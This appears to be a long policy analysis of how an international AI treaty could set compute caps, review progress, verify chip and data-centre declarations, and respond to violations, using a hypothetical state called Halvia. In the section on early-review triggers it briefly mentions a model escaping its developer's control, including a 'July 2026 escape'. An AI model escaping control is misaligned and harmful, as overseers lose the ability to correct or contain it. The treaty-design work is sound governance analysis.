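The tracker's count of six companies and METR's count of twelve can't be compared, so they don't show that compliance doubled. The tracker counted only companies that had met every part of the promise, while METR lists any company that published a suitable policy. METR also covers four more companies. Nobody seems to have repeated the tracker's stricter count.

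The frameworks also vary in what they commit companies to do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could already have written much better frameworks. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for their most important decisions, including whether to pause, which makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken a commitment.

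By summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as a model approached a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that its reviewers include several prominent researchers who share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the institute's index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. These are fair reasons to distrust the index's grades, but they matter less for the institute's claim about the pledges, because anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

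So companies were better at publishing a document, the easier promise, than at meeting the harder commitment in it. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update issued between the yearly reports by Bengio and colleagues, cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments with a similar result, in which companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-made content and worst on protecting model weights from theft. A treaty's reporting form should therefore require developers to state what they did and when, with any published framework treated as background.

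### The Hiroshima reports

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, produced a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through talks called the Hiroshima process. The OECD has run a reporting system for the code since February 2025. The OECD received 25 reports in the first round, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and released a simpler version of the reporting form in May 2026.

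At the end of November, the OECD's list had 35 reports dated 2026. At least 15 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had reported again, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which is a respectable rate for voluntary reporting. But more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new form (OECD, 2026), and fewer than half of them were on the list. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral were among those missing. No Chinese organisation has reported in either year.

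CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* explains that the OECD wanted these reports to let outsiders compare how companies manage risk. Comparison is difficult because companies describe their practices in narrative form and the OECD does not check what they write. The new form is meant to attract small businesses, and a Korean preparatory school now appears on the same list as OpenAI. More reports are welcome, but the total can rise every year without any improvement in the reports that matter for frontier AI. A treaty body should count how many frontier developers have filed complete figures and ignore the overall number.

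### What a scientific assessment can settle

Someone then has to judge whether the target is still strict enough, and scientists can do this without judging any state. For example, they can estimate how far the compute needed for a given ability has fallen since the last review. They can't tell from published research whether Halvia kept to its cap.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity, could do some of this work. According to the UN, the panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, covered seven areas, from trends in AI science to child safety, and its first full report is due in 2027. CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has released its* (2026) notes that the panel's mandate is to assess the science, not to prescribe policy. The panel could therefore report that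 a compute cap no longer stopped models from reaching some ability, but the parties would have to choose the new cap.

That separation helps protect the scientists from accusations of political bias. But the panel warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act. A treaty's scientists should have a much narrower job than covering seven broad areas. They should update a fixed set of estimates on a fixed date and include the range of uncertainty. The UN panel also plans shorter briefs between its main reports, which would suit a treaty.

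### What experts can learn from one state's report

In an expert review, a small team would examine Halvia alone. It would redo the calculations, ask the government about gaps, and publish a list of errors and missing entries. The Paris Agreement uses similar teams to review emissions reports. The team can conclude that a report is complete and consistent, but it can't detect a lie that is consistent throughout the report, because detecting one takes inspections and technical monitoring.

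Stelling and colleagues show how to keep such a review's judgements open to challenge. For each of their 780 scores, they gave a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disputed its score could see which sentence to argue about. They concede that a written commitment may not match what a company does in practice.

Choosing a review team would be awkward for AI because most of the people who best understand frontier training work for the companies under review or their rivals. China, for example, would be unlikely to welcome a former OpenAI engineer as a reviewer. The treaty body could keep a list of vetted experts, pick each team from it at random, and let the reviewed state reject one or two names.

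### What other governments can add

In a peer review, governments question one another and recommend changes. The largest example is the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states discuss each member's human rights record every four to five years. Each discussion lasts three and a half hours, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Taking stock*. Any state can make recommendations, and the state under review indicates which it accepts. It then has until the next review to carry them out and report on its progress.

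Regular reviews seem to work in part. UPR Info's *Beyond promises* (2014) found that states had fully or partly carried out 48% of recommendations two and a half years after their first review. The rate was 55% for recommendations that states had accepted and 19% for those they had only noted.

The gap between 55% and 19% doesn't prove that acceptance causes action, because governments probably accept what they already meant to do. They can also decline most recommendations. According to Boo, the British government once accepted only 40% of those it received, against a global average of 85%. Still, *State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review* (2019) found that recommendations broadly reflect a state's actual record, though it doesn't claim that they improve that record.

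Peer review can put political pressure on a government, but it is a poor way to establish facts. For AI, rivals could also use it to seek secrets, and most governments have nobody who could question a training report. Peer review should follow the expert review, so that diplomats argue over figures that experts have already examined. Each recommendation should name an action and a date. "Register all sites above 1,000 chips by June" is much easier to follow up than "strengthen oversight".

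### What all the parties can decide together

A collective stocktake assesses whether all the parties' efforts together are enough. That is the most important conclusion a review can reach, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) shows that a stocktake can easily end without any conclusion.

The NPT's 191 parties meet every five years to review the treaty and adopt a final text only by consensus. The 2015 conference failed when the United States blocked the text over a proposed meeting on the Middle East. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. In May 2026, after four weeks of talks, the parties failed for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on stating that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, while Iran rejected that line and wanted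 the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

Even if the parties had adopted the text, it would have contained little harsh criticism of anyone. The conference president cut it from 13 pages to eight to seek agreement, and the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the deletions, including criticism of growing arsenals and a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. The draft did include a plan for the next conference, in 2031, to discuss the nuclear powers' national reports in person, but the parties adopted none of the text.

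Kimball (2026) concludes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that states voice strong support for the treaty but their follow-through is weak. For example, the 2026 draft still urged nuclear powers to ratify the test ban that governments agreed in 1996.

But a treaty can achieve a lot even when its reviews fail. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the NPT's record on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons impressive, since far fewer states have them than analysts feared in the 1960s. The treaty's obligations stay in force and inspectors keep working whether or not diplomats agree on a text. Human rights reviews produce recommendations every time because each state makes its own recommendations without needing anyone else's approval. An AI treaty should require consensus for as few steps as possible.

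The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance avoids deadlock in a less useful way. The forum meets for two days a year, does not negotiate and received no new money from the UN's regular budget (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The two chairs wrote the summary themselves, so no government could veto it. The summary's recurring themes include closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries and protecting children (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*). The chairs could not measure any government's progress because there were no common targets.

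Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to produce a global plan with annexes, including a shared framework for testing frontier models and minimum standards for what developers disclose. This plan would give the Dialogue something to review. Its next session is in New York in May 2027.

### Why five years is too long

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how much of the company's research its coding agents can do without help. Agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March and 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

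A success rate can't keep doubling, because it stops at 100%. A better way to extend the trend is to use the odds, meaning successes divided by failures. For the shorter tasks, the odds rose from 0.23/0.77, or 0.30, to 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, which is a factor of about 2.85 in seven months. If that pace continued, the success rate would be

- 71% in May 2027
- 87% in December 2027
- 95% in July 2028.

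These figures are not forecasts, because they come from extending a line through two points, both one company's estimates about its own agents. Researchers may also start handing over harder tasks as the agents improve. But the pace would have to slow enormously before a five-year cycle made sense. If a regime held a review in March 2026, the next would be in March 2031. On this trend, agents would have nearly mastered these tasks more than two and a half years earlier.

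A compute cap gives a more direct way to choose the interval. If g is again the yearly gain in training efficiency, and the parties will let the cap loosen by no more than a factor of L between reviews, the longest interval in months is

12 × ln L ÷ ln g.

If the parties will tolerate a cap becoming twice as loose, a threefold yearly gain means they have to review it about every seven and a half months. Bengio and colleagues give a range of two to six for the yearly gain, so the interval could be anywhere from twelve months down to less than five.

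Old data shortens it further. If states report once a year, take three months to file, wait three more for a review, and then give two months' notice of a new cap, the oldest training run in the report is 20 months old when the cap changes. At a threefold yearly gain, the cap becomes more than six times looser in that time. With quarterly reports, one month to file, two to review and one month's notice, the oldest run is seven months old and the cap becomes about 1.9 times looser.

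Company policies change quickly too. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its safety framework in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by November. A state that described Anthropic's safeguards once a year could easily describe rules that no longer applied.

### A fixed calendar with early reviews

Annual reviews alone are a little too slow, but diplomats can't hold a full conference every five months. A regime can instead give the faster work to officials and scientists, and decide in advance what happens if governments disagree.

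| When | What happens | If the parties cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours to 15 days | Governments exchange incident notices | No agreement needed |
| Every quarter | States update their figures on chips, data centres and training runs | The treaty body names late reporters |
| Every six months | Scientists estimate how much the cap has loosened; the treaty body adjusts it within agreed limits | The scheduled cut takes effect |
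| Every year | States with frontier developers go through expert and peer review; all parties vote on the targets | The scheduled cuts continue |
| Every three years | The parties ask whether they are limiting the right thing | Existing targets stay in force |

The right-hand column matters most, because it means a government that dislikes a cut gains nothing by blocking the meeting. Under the NPT's rule, by contrast, a state can avoid criticism by preventing agreement.

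Some events should bring a review forward. Each trigger needs a number or a plain fact that sets it off and a deadline for meeting. For example:

- If a new model matches an older reference model with half the compute, scientists recalculate the cap within 30 days.
- If agents at any developer complete half of a standard set of four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided, the parties meet within 60 days.
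- If a model escapes its developer's control, or someone steals a frontier model's weights, the parties meet within seven days.
- If a state with a frontier developer is 30 days late with its report, or gives notice that it is leaving, the parties meet within 30 days.

Drafters can test triggers against a past year. The July 2026 escape would have brought the parties together within a week. The research-task trigger would not have gone off by October, when OpenAI's figure was 35%, but it would around February 2027 if the odds continued on the same trend. Drafters who think that is too late can lower the threshold to 25%, which the agents passed between March and October.

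Companies would have reasons to avoid setting off triggers. A developer could choose harder tasks, give its agents less computing power or stop measuring. Independent testers should therefore hold the standard tasks and run them on every frontier model. Governments may also complain about false alarms, though an unnecessary meeting does little harm compared with a missed warning. The more serious risk is that a crisis takes over the whole review. Chatham House argues that the NPT conferences should not be the main place to settle active crises, because states that must take sides on a war will almost certainly deadlock. The parties to an AI treaty should likewise hold emergency meetings separately, so that a dispute over one escaped model can't delay the yearly decision on the cap.

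### Signs that the reviews are failing

Late reports are the easiest warning sign to spot, but an average punctuality rate can hide the most important ones. If 190 states without large data centres report on time and the United States and China do not, 99% of reports are on time, but the treaty body knows almost nothing about large data centres. It should publish the share of the world's declared AI chips that up-to-date reports cover.

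Reports can also arrive on time with figures that nobody can compare. Even simple attendance counts can differ. The chairs' summary of the Geneva Dialogue gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. Both may be right if the counting methods differed. Two governments' figures for "training compute" could differ by far more, for example if only one includes fine-tuning. If reviewers spend most of their time converting one state's figures into another's, the parties should fix the reporting form before they negotiate anything else.

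A final text that judges no state is hard to recognise as a failure, because the parties will present it as a success. One test is to count the sentences that record whether a named state met its target. If there are none for two years running, the parties should let the experts publish their findings without the permission of the states concerned. The parties should also be suspicious if states accept nearly every recommendation but carry out a shrinking share of them, since that suggests governments have learned to accept recommendations just to end the meeting.

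## Verify what the reports say

Inspectors need evidence from outside Halvia's report to catch a consistent lie in it. They have to establish whether the declarations are *correct*, meaning that the listed chips and training runs are what Halvia says they are, and *complete*, meaning that nothing is left out. Halvia's first report described its training runs correctly but was incomplete because it omitted a rented hall with 4,000 chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in much the same way, into verifying that declared uses of computing follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

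Some of the worst failures have involved programmes that states did not declare. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated Iran's secret nuclear programme and found a violation only after an opposition group exposed the programme in 2002. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons, which broke a treaty that had no inspectors.

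### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that inspectors must supervise any group of chips big enough to break the agreement. Inspectors therefore have to keep monitored sites within the rules, make sure that new chips go only to those sites, and find existing chips held elsewhere. Success at one task can make another easier. For example, if inspectors can ensure that every new chip goes to a monitored site, they need to search thoroughly for hidden chips only when a state joins, because the hidden stock can't grow after that.

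Scher and colleagues propose that members accept continuous verification of how they use their chips at monitored sites. If inspectors still couldn't tell what some of the chips were doing, the operator would have to turn those chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work even if the compute threshold falls, because inspectors monitor each chip and can have a whole building's power cut at a single point. They are probably right that this is technically feasible, but a government that has to shut down its hospitals' software whenever inspectors are unsure will soon regret signing. Much of the benefit of better monitoring would therefore go to honest members, who could keep their chips running.

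Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals and found that the drafters had concentrated on monitored sites and paid less attention to new chips and hidden ones. However, the search for hidden chips is likely to fail first.

### Why the search for hidden chips fails first

By July 2026 Epoch AI had traced all but 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China. The other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace most of these and leave about a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But if the missing chips matched H100s, even a tenth of them could reach a cap of 10^25 FLOP in about three days.

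Epoch AI has also become much better at finding data centers. Its database covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025, at 13 American sites (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*), and an estimated 44% by September 2026, at 86 sites (*AI data centers*). It now lists 99 sites. Epoch AI made this progress without the right to enter any of the buildings. The remaining sites will probably be harder to find, because Epoch AI relies on company announcements, news reports, databases and satellite images, and it started with large sites whose owners made little effort to hide them.

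Outsiders can estimate the size of large sites even in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates a data centre in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts, with computing power equal to 81,000 H100s. That is 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre, the figure is only 0.8 kilowatts, because the chips there do more computing with the same power. An inspector who knew a site's power consumption but not its chips could misjudge its computing power by a factor of two or three.

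The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. At these sites, analysts can often make out the main halls, cooling equipment and electrical substations, and can follow construction from month to month, but they can't see the chips inside. In case studies in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, the images didn't always match what the companies had announced. That makes satellites useful for checking declared sites as well as looking for undeclared ones.

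The 10-megawatt limit for reliable satellite detection comes from a single open study, in which a program identified every data centre in the sample above that size and missed every one below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined owner could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

A lower compute cap makes the search harder, because a smaller site is then enough to break it. At 40% of their rated speed, the chips needed to reach various caps in about a month are:

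| Training cap | H100s needed | Power they draw | Data centres in the world above that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 335 to 1,325 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 1 megawatt | No direct estimate; between the other two rows |
| 10^23 FLOP | 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts in the last column are 2023 estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, so the true numbers are probably higher now. If the parties cut a cap of 10^25 to a third of its level each year to keep up with better algorithms, the cap would reach the second row in just over two years. Satellites would then no longer reliably find a site that could break the cap in a month. Power bills would not identify the sites in the last row either, because many ordinary businesses use about as much electricity.

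### Why new chips are easier to follow

Inspectors have a much better chance of tracking new chips because the supply chain is concentrated. TSMC makes the logic chips, and no other company can match its scale in advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory. In the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would track each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If they couldn't track a factory's output, members would halt its production.

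*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends putting more effort into tracking chips than into searching for buildings. One reason is that a secret factory for frontier AI chips isn't feasible today, according to the paper. If one became feasible later, it would still be larger than the data centres inspectors would be looking for by then. Another reason is that several data centres may increasingly be able to work together as one, so finding a large building may matter less than knowing where all the chips are.

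Ownership is concentrated too. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone has about a quarter. A chip register could start with the accounts of those five companies and cover most of the world's capacity. It would also have to record who rents the chips, because most frontier developers don't own the ones they use (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Owners*).

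The concentration won't last forever. Huawei, a leading Chinese maker of AI chips, is short of high-bandwidth memory, but Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory will narrow from a factor of 73 in 2026 to 11 in 2028. Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should meanwhile grow from a factor of nearly three to nine. Multiplied together, these figures put Nvidia's total lead in computing power at roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but a register covering only Western suppliers and their customers would miss a growing part of China's supply, which is the part Washington worries about most. The register could cover that part only if China let inspectors into its factories.

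### Tools that inspectors could use now

Physical inspection needs no new technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips, and installing cameras to make sure no chips are removed. Giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology, so the shortage of sensors is less of an obstacle if governments really want an agreement.

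Ansari rates 20 hardware tools on a scale from deployable to speculative. The deployable ones include inspection, rough power monitoring, analysis of trade data, and cloud companies' records of who rented which chips and for how long. Cloud companies already keep these records for billing. The records don't cover chips that developers run in their own buildings, and no provider can see what a customer does elsewhere.

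Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are also close to ready, and Baker and colleagues call them relatively simple. Tips and interviews can reveal an undeclared site, as they did in Iran. How well they work is hard to predict because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. An engineer who reports a secret government project may go to prison, so a treaty should offer informants a confidential channel, and asylum if they need it.

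Ordinary inspections can come too late. Halvia's site could reach the compute cap in two weeks, so a monthly visit might come after the model was finished. A camera can show that the chips are still in their racks, but inspectors need other tools to find out whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

### Tools that still need research

Researchers are making progress with power sensors. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a current probe to one Nvidia H200 chip and trained a program to recognise permitted work. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is excellent for one chip, but at the same rate Halvia's 20,000 chips would set off about 2,300 false alarms an hour. A real system could compare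 many chips and ignore an alarm on only one of them, which would probably help a great deal, though an experiment on one chip can't show how much.

Recognising training is also easier than measuring total computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone constrain hidden computing only weakly. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the amount that could be hidden fell to about 6% of the machine's capacity in the most favourable case. At Halvia's site, 6% of a year's capacity is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the cap, so inspectors would want other evidence as well.

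*Re-running declared work* is a spot check on a developer's records. During training, the developer saves the model's weights at regular points and records the data used in between. An inspector picks some stretches at random, starts from the saved weights, repeats the training, and checks that the result matches the next saved point. Suppose the developer has falsified a tenth of the stretches. An inspector who re-runs 22 of them has about a 90% chance of picking at least one false one, because

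1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90.

If the whole run had 1,000 stretches, the inspector would repeat only 2.2% of the work. But the inspector would need the developer's code, data and weights, which are what a rival would most like to steal. So the check would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trusted, and they would have to build one first.

Network measurement might reveal less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's link to the outside world, which could provide raw evidence for later checks on declared work. The design is still schematic and does not cover undeclared sites.

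*Hardware attestation* means that a chip produces a signed record of what it has run, which outsiders can check. Some AI chips already have security features that could form the basis for this, but Nvidia designed those in the H100 to protect cloud customers, not to convince a foreign government that has reason to distrust the chip's owner. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with full monitoring features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. If work began now, they would come into general use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Attaching a secure processor to existing chips could be quicker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that one version of this could be ready in less than two years.

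Ansari argues that AI inspectors could rely on evidence of tampering, as the IAEA does with its own equipment, so such hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. A modest form of attestation, which would show where a chip is but not what it is doing, could arrive much sooner. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one thousandth of a second proves that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

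| Tool | What it helps inspectors check | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips are present | Usable now | Can't show what the chips are computing |
| Chip register | Where new chips go | Sales data usable now; full register within reach | May miss chips sold before it started |
| Cloud companies' records | Who rented how much computing | Usable now | Leave out privately run chips |
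| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Usable now | Depend on someone willing to talk |
| Power measurement | Roughly how much a site is doing | Rough readings now; detailed ones in research | Weak evidence of total computing |
| Network measurement | Whether traffic fits the declared work | In research | Covers only known sites |
| Re-running declared work | Whether training records are true | In research | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
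| Hardware attestation | Where a chip is and what it has run | Location checks soon; the rest in research | Slow to spread through the world's chips |

Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature. That is fair for a treaty that limits what each chip may compute, but a treaty that began by registering chips and inspecting large sites could use the tools in the top half of the table.

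### How arms control inspectors worked

States have often signed arms control agreements with much weaker checks than these. Tefera and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight at all. In others, states reported on themselves or could only raise concerns with one another. Such weak checks can work if governments can detect violations from a distance, as with the 1963 test ban, but not for secret training runs. Agreements with independent verification peaked in the 1990s, when states concluded 17, and fell to zero in the 2000s.

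Even a good inspection system can stop when relations get worse. New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and let each country inspect the other's. Inspections paused during the pandemic. Russia formally halted them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the weapons limits, as Wasil and colleagues recount, but neither could still check this through inspections. The treaty expired without a successor in February 2026, more than three years after Russia halted inspections. An AI treaty should therefore also use evidence that members can collect without each other's permission, such as satellite images and data on chip sales.

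*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines who carried out inspections under 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and used inspectors from an international institution 4.9% of the time. Treaties with more members used international inspectors 47.4% of the time. Mutual visits are hard to organise among many states, and a state can less easily dismiss neutral inspectors' findings as politically motivated.

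The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles shows how much inspection two rivals can accept. For 13 years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. At a data centre, the nearest equivalent of the factory gate is the outside network link, because a finished model can be sent out over it.

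Staffing AI inspections on the Votkinsk scale would be expensive but affordable. Thirty inspectors at each of the 99 data centres that Epoch AI lists would come to about 3,000 people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior engineers at frontier companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year. At $500,000 each, the inspectors' pay would total $1.5 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates the Horinger site alone cost to build. Recruiting the inspectors would be harder, because those at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000, and AI companies would want to hire anyone good enough to inspect them. However, many inspectors would only count chips and check seals, which doesn't require an understanding of frontier training.

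An agreement that begins with the United States and China will probably rely on mutual inspection at first, since two-party treaties nearly always have. An international inspectorate could cover the other members and later join the American and Chinese teams. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would have that inspectorate rely mainly on continuous monitoring and visit when something looks wrong. International inspectors have used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other have.

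They also want unusual readings to trigger inspections automatically. Under the chemical weapons treaty, any member can request a "challenge inspection", which can start within 12 hours of notice (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). But Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that states have not used formal challenge inspections against suspects protected by a great power. With automatic triggers, a small country would not have to accuse China or the United States. The triggers would need a low false-alarm rate, or inspectors would waste time visiting data centres where nothing had happened.

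### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Evidence that reassures one government may expose another's secrets. The United States rejected a proposal for verifying compliance with the biological weapons treaty because it was concerned about companies' proprietary information. A vaccine factory uses much the same equipment as a weapons factory, so inspectors can't check for weapons without seeing how the company makes its vaccines. Inspecting AI data centres raises the same problem, since one data centre may run commercial products, scientific research and military planning.

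Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better monitoring can shrink the range of agreements that both sides would accept. Suppose Halvia sends a rival government regular totals of how much computing its site has done. The totals might reveal how often its company runs experiments and how reliable its chips are. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers, they might also suggest when the next model will be ready. The rival can also store the data and analyse it again later with better AI.

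Halvia expects this, so it offers less data. The rival then doubts Halvia's compliance more, and politicians who dislike the treaty say these doubts prove it can't work. To satisfy them, the rival's negotiators ask for still more access, which makes Halvia more worried about spying. A better sensor can start this cycle as easily as end it, because a sensor that detects more violations may also reveal more secrets.

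Daley proposes three remedies, which are meant to slow the cycle because nothing can stop it completely:

- *Filterability* means that inspectors can separate evidence of compliance from everything else. Halvia should be able to check what they collected, what they kept and whom they told. The inspectorate would also test how much someone could learn by combining many separate answers.
- Trusted experts should test claims that cheating is possible, under conditions the parties agreed in advance. They would publish their conclusions and the range of uncertainty, but keep the methods secret so that they didn't write a manual for cheats.
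- The two sides should test monitoring tools together before they settle their negotiating positions. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, and a later treaty used its work. That took two decades, so Daley wants much shorter rounds for AI.

Joint testing looks like the best place to start, because laboratories can begin unofficially and neither government has to accept a limit first. Filterability is more ambitious. Daley says nobody knows whether it can work against a state determined to learn more, and Halvia can't prevent a rival's intelligence service from combining treaty data with what it already has.

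The argument applies to some tools more than others. A satellite image of a roof reveals little that a rival couldn't buy from a commercial supplier, and a count of chips reveals less than a continuous record of how they are used. Negotiators could start with the tools that reveal the least and ask for more only when they can name a violation that would otherwise go undetected. Daley also assumes that both governments want early warning of each other's progress, but a government that expects to win the race may not want this.

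### How much checking is enough?

In early 1963 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the treaty would have needed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the Americans wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and the treaty's wording, and the talks failed. The ban they signed that summer left out underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections.

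Science could not have settled whether three or seven inspections was the right number. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 50 unexplained tremors a year and ten of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random, three inspections have a 50% chance of finding at least one test, and seven have an 81% chance. If only one tremor is a test, the chances fall to 6% and 14%. A seismologist can calculate these figures, but can't say whether an 81% chance of getting caught would deter Moscow, or whether a 50% chance of catching Moscow should satisfy the US Senate.

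AI may be closer to the case with a single test. A country developing nuclear weapons usually wants many tests, but one secret training run could produce the AI model a country wants. The run lasts weeks or months, which gives inspectors more time than an explosion would. But as Daley points out, they have to find it before the developer finishes and copies the model.

The parties should therefore write down what they consider adequate verification. They might require, for example, a 90% chance of detecting any undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP before it is complete, with no more than five unnecessary inspections per country each year. Governments would still argue about the 90%, and no one can yet calculate the actual chance of detection with much confidence. But opponents of the treaty who described a way to cheat would also have to show that it brought the chance of detection below the agreed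 level.

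## Respond when a party breaks its commitments

When inspectors found 4,000 unregistered chips in Halvia, the other parties gave its government six months to fix the register. They would be foolish to answer a secret training run the same way. A sensible response depends on whether the government was unable to comply, read an unclear rule differently, or chose to cheat.

### Help or punish?

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. They mostly sign treaties that suit them, then fall short because the wording is vague, they lack money or trained officials, or change takes longer than they expected. On this *managerial* view, a treaty body should clarify the rules and offer help, since sanctions are expensive and states rarely agree to impose them.

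George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance records look good mainly because most treaties require little. They call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have without it. In this *enforcement* view, a deeper treaty needs harsher penalties because it gives each member more to gain by cheating.

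Both sides expect high compliance rates, so those rates can't settle the argument. A better test compares an easy, unenforced rule with a costly, enforced one. Ronald Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) describes such a pair of rules for oil tankers. Captains kept breaking the limits on oil discharges at sea because hardly anyone could catch them. Owners obeyed a later, much more expensive rule requiring separate tanks for ballast water, because a ship without them could not get the certificates it needed to trade. That supports the enforcement view, although the second rule worked mostly by making violations difficult, and authorities had few violators to punish.

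Both views can be right about different duties in the same treaty. A small country that files its chip figures late probably needs a spreadsheet and some staff training. A government that left fine-tuning out of its count may have misread the rules. But a three-month run on thousands of chips is no accident, and a cap on frontier training is about as deep as a commitment can get.

A company may also have cheated without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest that reporting duties could help settle who is to blame, because a cloud provider or host government should normally notice a violation before international inspectors do. If Halvia reports the run promptly, the other parties can treat it as a company's crime, but if it says nothing for two months, they have reason to suspect the government.

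### A ladder of responses

Most treaties respond in steps, so that a misunderstanding doesn't lead straight to sanctions. For AI, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Who decides | Majority needed | Can the accused block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Any party, or the inspectorate | None | No |
| Consultation | The inspectorate | None | No, but it can refuse to attend |
| Action plan | The inspectorate and the accused | Both must agree | Yes, but refusal leads to a finding |
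| Published finding | A panel of independent experts | Simple majority | No |
| Loss of privileges, such as votes and shared computing | All parties except the accused | Two thirds of those voting | Only with enough allies |
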